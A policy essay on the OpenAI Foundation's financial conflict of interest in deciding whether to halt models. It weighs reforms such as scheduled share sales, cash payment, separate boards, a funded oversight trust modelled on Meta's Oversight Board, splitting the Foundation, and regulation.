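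A larger equity stake probably would not have saved OpenAI's board after it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Investors had no votes to reinstate him, and the decisive threat came from employees. If the nonprofit had owned 26% of a company valued at $86 billion, it would have had about $22 billion to lose when the staff threatened to leave, which would have given it another reason to give in.

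## What would separate the money from the oversight?

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need its ordinary shares to oversee OpenAI. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition point out that the foundation could sell all of them and still choose OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N stock. They were warning investors about who will control the company, but the same fact means that a reformer could remove the foundation's financial stake without removing its power to choose directors.

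Some reforms would reduce how much the Foundation loses when it halts a model. Others would leave its wealth unchanged and let people who aren't responsible for that wealth decide whether to halt a model.

### Selling on a fixed schedule

EyesOnOpenAI urges the Foundation to diversify, but only in general terms. The Foundation hasn't ruled it out. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the Foundation's spokesperson said the holding will support its mission, and selling shares to pay for grants would be consistent with that.

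Some share sales could start before OpenAI lists on the stock market. Thrive Capital, one of its main investors, was selling part of its stake in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define the firm*). Larger sales will probably have to wait for the listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027. It filed preliminary papers in June (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*).

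Suppose it does, and that each year from 2028 the Foundation sells 5% of the shares it holds now. If it owns 22% of the company, it would sell 1.1% of the company a year, worth almost $14 billion at November's valuation. The table assumes the warrant keeps adding exposure equal to about 7% of the company. The last column uses the earlier invented example of a three-month delay that would save 50,000 lives, and excludes the warrant.

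| Yearly sales completed | Ordinary shares, as part of the company | Exposure with the warrant | Harm needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 29% | About 124,000 lives |
| 5 | 16.5% | 23.5% | About 94,000 lives |
| 10 | 11% | 18% | About 64,000 lives |

After five years, three-quarters of the conflict from the ordinary shares would remain, or about four-fifths of the total conflict including the warrant. After ten years, half of the conflict from the ordinary shares would remain, and a little over three-fifths of the total. In the example, the Foundation would still release the model until its thirteenth sale, in 2040.

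Even this understates the problem, because the Foundation's loss from a fall in the share price depends on the dollar value of its shares. If the price rose by 7% a year, the half of the holding that remained after ten years would be worth about as much as the whole is now, and a 1% fall would cost the Foundation about as much as it would today.

Selling faster would work much better. US securities rules would probably let the Foundation sell 1% of the company every three months, which would leave it with about 2% after five years. In the example, the Foundation would start choosing the delay after three and a half years.

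The Foundation should fix the dates of its share sales and the number of shares in advance. Otherwise its directors could postpone a sale when the price was low, and they would have a reason to avoid a halt just before a sale. Securities rules let insiders sell under a written plan that they adopt when they have no important undisclosed information. Because the SSC sees unpublished test results, the board would have to choose carefully when to adopt the plan. The Foundation would still have a stake in the price under a fixed plan, because a halt that lowered it by 10% would cost about $1.4 billion on that year's sale.

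The main objection to selling is that it would leave less money for future grants. The next table compares keeping all the shares with selling them on the slow schedule. It assumes that the share price rises or falls steadily, that the Foundation earns a 7% return on whatever it buys with the proceeds, and that it makes no grants in the meantime.

| OpenAI's share price after ten years | Wealth if the Foundation keeps everything | Wealth if it sells 5% of the original holding a year |
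|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | $2.75 trillion | About $2.1 trillion |
| Unchanged | $275 billion | About $330 billion |
| A tenth of today's | $28 billion | About $88 billion |

If OpenAI does spectacularly well, selling costs the Foundation almost a quarter of its wealth, but it still has $2.1 trillion, far more than any charity has ever given away. If OpenAI does badly, selling triples what is left. It would be hard to argue that the extra $600 billion in the first case matters more than the $60 billion in the second.

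The Foundation's board could adopt a schedule by itself. The attorneys general would find it harder to impose one. Their conditions don't mention diversification, so they would need either a new agreement or a court ruling that the directors had neglected their duty to diversify.

### Cash in place of shares

In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the UCLA nonprofit lawyer suggested a mix of cash and equity, and said the company might have to pay out some cash every year. The nonprofit had not yet agreed to any price. She compared a charity that owns shares it can't sell to someone waiting for a relative to die and leave them money. Wiblin thought accepting only equity would be irresponsible, because grants for AI safety would do the most good before the technology matured.

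Paying the Foundation in cash would reduce the conflict, since it would keep any payment it had already received, whatever it decided about a model. Yearly payments would help only if the amount were fixed. If OpenAI Group owed the Foundation $2 billion a year, a small fall in the company's value would hardly affect the debt. If the company instead owed a percentage of its profits, the Foundation would still lose money by holding back a profitable model.

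Chan Loui expected OpenAI to be too short of cash to pay the Foundation much, and its 2025 losses support that. Investors could supply the money instead. If a tenth of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 had been used to buy shares from the Foundation, the Foundation would have received about $12 billion.

The best time to insist on cash was before the restructuring closed, but the price may come up again. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Attorney General Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Aguilar and Bracy write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. But according to the 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with Tyler Whitmer, the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check the deal. Both accounts could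 be true if the advisers' work was never made public.

Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that a court or regulator could order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation. That might be fair to the charity, but it would worsen the conflict of interest. With another 5% of the company, the Foundation would lose about $625 million more for every 1% fall in the company's value. If the Foundation turns out to be owed more, its supporters should ask for cash instead of equity.

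### What could be done about the warrant?

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics. Disclosure would take almost no effort and would show whether the warrant depends on the share price only in 2040 or at any time before then. It wouldn't change the Foundation's incentives, but it would let outsiders calculate them.

No one appears to have publicly advocated cancelling or rewriting the warrant. Cancelling it without compensation would benefit OpenAI's other shareholders, whose stakes the warrant would otherwise dilute. The Foundation would give up an asset probably worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, and the attorneys general would be very unlikely to approve.

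Swapping the warrant for ordinary shares of equal value makes more sense. At the end of 2025, $26.8 billion would have bought about 5% of the company. By the earlier estimates, the warrant responded to the share price like an additional stake of 6% to 9%, so the swap would have slightly reduced the Foundation's exposure. The Foundation would also have stopped benefiting from volatility, and it could later sell the new shares on the same schedule as the rest.

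The Foundation would miss out on some of the gain if OpenAI's value rose enormously. It would also need an outside appraiser, because the directors who sit on both boards would be on both sides of the deal.

### Why a blind trust wouldn't be blind

Politicians who own shares sometimes put them in a blind trust, where an independent manager buys and sells without telling them. Because they don't know which shares they own, they can't favour those companies. The Foundation could do the same with its shares, though nobody prominent in the debate seems to have proposed it.

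The arrangement would fail at first, because every director would know that the trust held about $275 billion of OpenAI stock. For the same reason, US federal ethics rules treat an official who puts shares in a blind trust as still having an interest in them until the trustee reports having sold them.

The manager also could not sell secretly, because after a listing anyone who owns more than 5% of the company will have to report the holding publicly. The directors could become unsure what the trust owned only after it had sold more than three-quarters of the present stake, and by then the sales would have removed most of the conflict.

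An independent manager could still help by carrying out a sale schedule. The people who see safety tests would no longer decide when to sell, so investors would have less reason to read a sale as a warning about a model. The Foundation's board could appoint a manager without anyone else's permission, and the fees would be small compared with the sums involved.

### A board and staff of its own

Critics have pushed more for independent people than for a different endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation wants nonprofit assets to have separate governance, as they did after California's health insurance conversions. Not For Private Gain has asked for a chief executive who is independent of the company, full-time staff and outside experts for the SSC, and written records, made at the time, of the committee's important decisions. It does not demand entirely separate boards, but says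 directors may find it too hard to keep their two loyalties apart, and that recognising and fixing this would be an important test of the Foundation's board.

Its statement also explains how dual service could misdirect the Foundation's main power, the right to choose the company's board. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal first to the company, that right does little for the public and mainly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

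With separate boards, the Foundation would lose some first-hand knowledge of the business. It could recover much of it by giving every SSC member the access to company board meetings that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, already has.

The committee's staff should be the Foundation's own employees. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation people and resources free of charge, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that governs this. An engineer on loan would still have to consider her career at the company when advising the committee to delay its next model.

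The critics also want to know whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Early on, that lawyer could advise whether the mission-only rule bars the committee from considering the endowment. If the answer is unclear, the Foundation could adopt a written policy that its own wealth must not be a factor in safety decisions, and the attorneys general could add the same wording to their conditions.

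The Foundation's board could do nearly all of this now, and the staff would cost a tiny fraction of its wealth. But new directors would still be responsible for the same shares. In the earlier model, replacing every dual director would leave s at 22%, and directors who worked only for the charity might worry even more about its assets than their predecessors did.

### How Meta paid for its own critics

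Facebook, now Meta, tried to make its Oversight Board independent by giving it cash. The board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. It can make binding rulings on particular cases but can only advise on wider policy.

Facebook put the money for its Oversight Board in a trust, so that trustees stood between the company and the Board. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust would run the payroll, review the budget, and formally appoint and remove the Board's members. Facebook contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. When the Board announced the second contribution, it explained that the company can't take the money back and that the trustees can spend it only on the Board. The Board owned no stake in the company, so a ruling that hurt the company's share price would not reduce the money already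 in the trust.

But the money ran down. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Oversight Board running through 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's chairs, presented the payment as a renewed commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. But according to sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected more layoffs.

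The trust therefore protected past payments but not future ones, and the Board ended up in a position like Mozilla's with Google. A larger payment at the start would have prevented this. A trust that spends a fraction y of its assets each year needs

E = b / y

to support a yearly budget of b. At $30 million a year and a 4% spending rate, E is $750 million. Meta's first two contributions came to $280 million, enough for about nine years of such budgets but not for a permanent institution.

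Meta also kept influence that didn't depend on the yearly budget. It ran the search for the first trustees. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* argued that the Board's credibility depended on the independence of a trust that the company funded and whose trustees it appointed. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), the charter that sets the Board's authority can be amended only if the company and a majority of the Board's members agree. Meta therefore can't narrow that authority alone, but it can stop anyone from widening it. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) also requires the company's consent for some of the trustees' actions.

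Meta can also weaken the Board by giving it less to do. Platformer's sources said the company had recently been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it.

For OpenAI, this would mean paying the full amount at the start and giving the company no role in appointments. A budget of $100 million a year for the SSC would need a trust of $2.5 billion, which the Foundation could raise by selling less than 1% of its shares. No one seems to have proposed such a trust for OpenAI. It would guarantee that the committee could pay its investigators whatever happened to the share price. But the committee's members would still be directors of a charity with a fortune in OpenAI stock, so the trust would need to be part of a larger change.

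### Splitting the Foundation in two

That larger change could be to split the Foundation in two. An oversight body would keep the Class N stock, the veto and a $2.5 billion trust invested outside OpenAI. A separate grantmaking charity would take the ordinary shares and the warrant and would have no say over models.

This exact plan also seems to have no public advocate, though others have proposed parts of it. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have created the grantmaker but not the overseer. EyesOnOpenAI wants the nonprofit's assets under an independent charity, according to Economic Security Project, but its published demands don't specify who would then hold the veto.

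The split would immediately bring the overseer's own stake to zero, with no need for a listing or buyers. The overseer's directors would have no duty to look after the shares, so nobody could argue that they had to weigh a $2.75 billion loss against a delay.

Directors might still care about the loss after a split, however. The director in the earlier example released the model because she believed in the grants, and she could go on believing in them after another charity had taken over the work. A split should help a good deal, because the grants would no longer be her responsibility, and people generally give more weight to losses they have a duty to prevent. A sale would help more, because the buyers would bear the loss and the grants would be safe.

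The grantmaker's votes would create a new danger, because as an ordinary investor it might join Microsoft and others in dismissing a company director who favoured caution. The agreement that divided the Foundation would have to require the grantmaker to vote against any dismissal the overseer opposed.

Tax law is another obstacle. If the oversight body became a private foundation, the limits on business holdings could force it to give up the Class N stock. With $100 million a year of investment income, it would need about $11 million a year in qualifying public support to reach the 10% minimum for a public charity. Only about $2.2 million from any one private donor could count towards that, so it would need at least five such donors, and it would have to show in other ways that it was seeking public support. A noncharitable trust like Anthropic's LTBT would avoid the problem, but the attorneys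 general would have much less power over it than over a charity.

The grantmaker might also become a private foundation, and would then have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. That could benefit the public.

The Foundation's board would have to approve the split. Moving the Class N stock would almost certainly require 21 days' notice to Bonta, and he could insist that the overseer start with a new board. The split would achieve very little if the same people ran both charities.

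### Could regulators do the job instead?

A public agency with the power to hold back dangerous models would make the Foundation's conflict of interest matter less, because the Foundation would no longer be the last check. It would also reduce the conflict itself, because rules that delayed OpenAI's competitors too would cost the Foundation less than delaying OpenAI alone.

Existing regulators can do only part of this. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. Aguilar and Bracy argue that investors need to know a charity controls the company. Disclosure would also help oversight by preparing investors for a halt. But the SEC protects investors and has no mandate to judge whether a model is safe. Aguilar and Bracy also complain that the SEC has proposed less disclosure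 for the most valuable listings.

The attorneys general have a more direct power. According to Not For Private Gain, they can intervene if, for commercial reasons, the SSC fails to halt a dangerous model. They would have to learn of the failure in time and prove that the motive was commercial, and they don't have as many AI specialists as an AI lab does. The critics therefore ask them not to rely only on what OpenAI tells them.

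Creating a licensing agency would take legislation, probably from Congress. The agency could be slow or hold back useful models for poor reasons. The government would also acquire a financial interest in OpenAI if it accepted the 5% stake that the company has suggested.

### Would anyone heed an overseer without shares?

Meta's Oversight Board is a somewhat encouraging example. It issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and the company carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta was free to ignore them all. The percentage probably overstates the Board's influence, because it counts a clearer explanation to users the same as an expensive change of policy, and companies tend to accept the less expensive recommendations.

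The SSC should be harder to ignore than Meta's overseer, to which Meta could send fewer questions. Under the contract that the attorneys general describe, OpenAI Group needs the SSC's approval for safety decisions. That power doesn't depend on the Foundation's wealth, and a larger stake probably wouldn't have saved OpenAI's board in 2023.

Selling shares would leave the Foundation with less power to vote against dismissing company directors, but the Foundation could keep 5% of the company as a buffer. In the three-month delay example, an overseer with a 5% stake would make the cautious choice, since it would wait if the delay saved at least 32,000 lives.

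### How the options compare

| Option | Public advocate? | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 5% of the original holding a year | For selling, but not this timetable | Half the stake in ten years | The other half and the warrant |
| Pay partly in cash | Yes | The part of the stake that cash replaces | The remaining shares |
| Disclose the warrant | Yes | Doubt about when it pays | Its incentives |
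| Swap the warrant for ordinary shares | No | The reward for volatility | A larger ordinary stake |
| Hire an independent manager | No | Insiders' control over the timing of sales | The stake, which everyone knows about |
| Separate the boards and staff the SSC | Mostly | Divided loyalties and lack of expertise | The whole stake |
| Fund the SSC from a cash trust | No | Doubt about its budget | The whole stake |
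| Split the Foundation | Not in this form | The overseer's duty to protect the shares | Its concern for the other charity's grants |
| Rely on regulators | For more scrutiny | Reliance on the Foundation as the last check | Most of the Foundation's own conflict |

Fast sales and an independent, well-staffed board would work best together. Sales would reduce the foundation's stake, and a new board would address most of the remaining conflict of interest. The board could hire staff this month, but large sales probably have to wait until after the listing. If the shares proved hard to sell, splitting the foundation would be a good substitute.

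Almost every option except new regulation needs the consent of the Foundation's board, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company. The attorneys general obtained their conditions in 2025 because OpenAI wanted them to agree not to object to the restructuring. They may have similar leverage before the listing, since investors won't want to buy into an unresolved dispute with the state. According to Aguilar and Bracy, Bonta's office has confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it is investigating OpenAI. Any settlement could include a sale schedule or a separate board.
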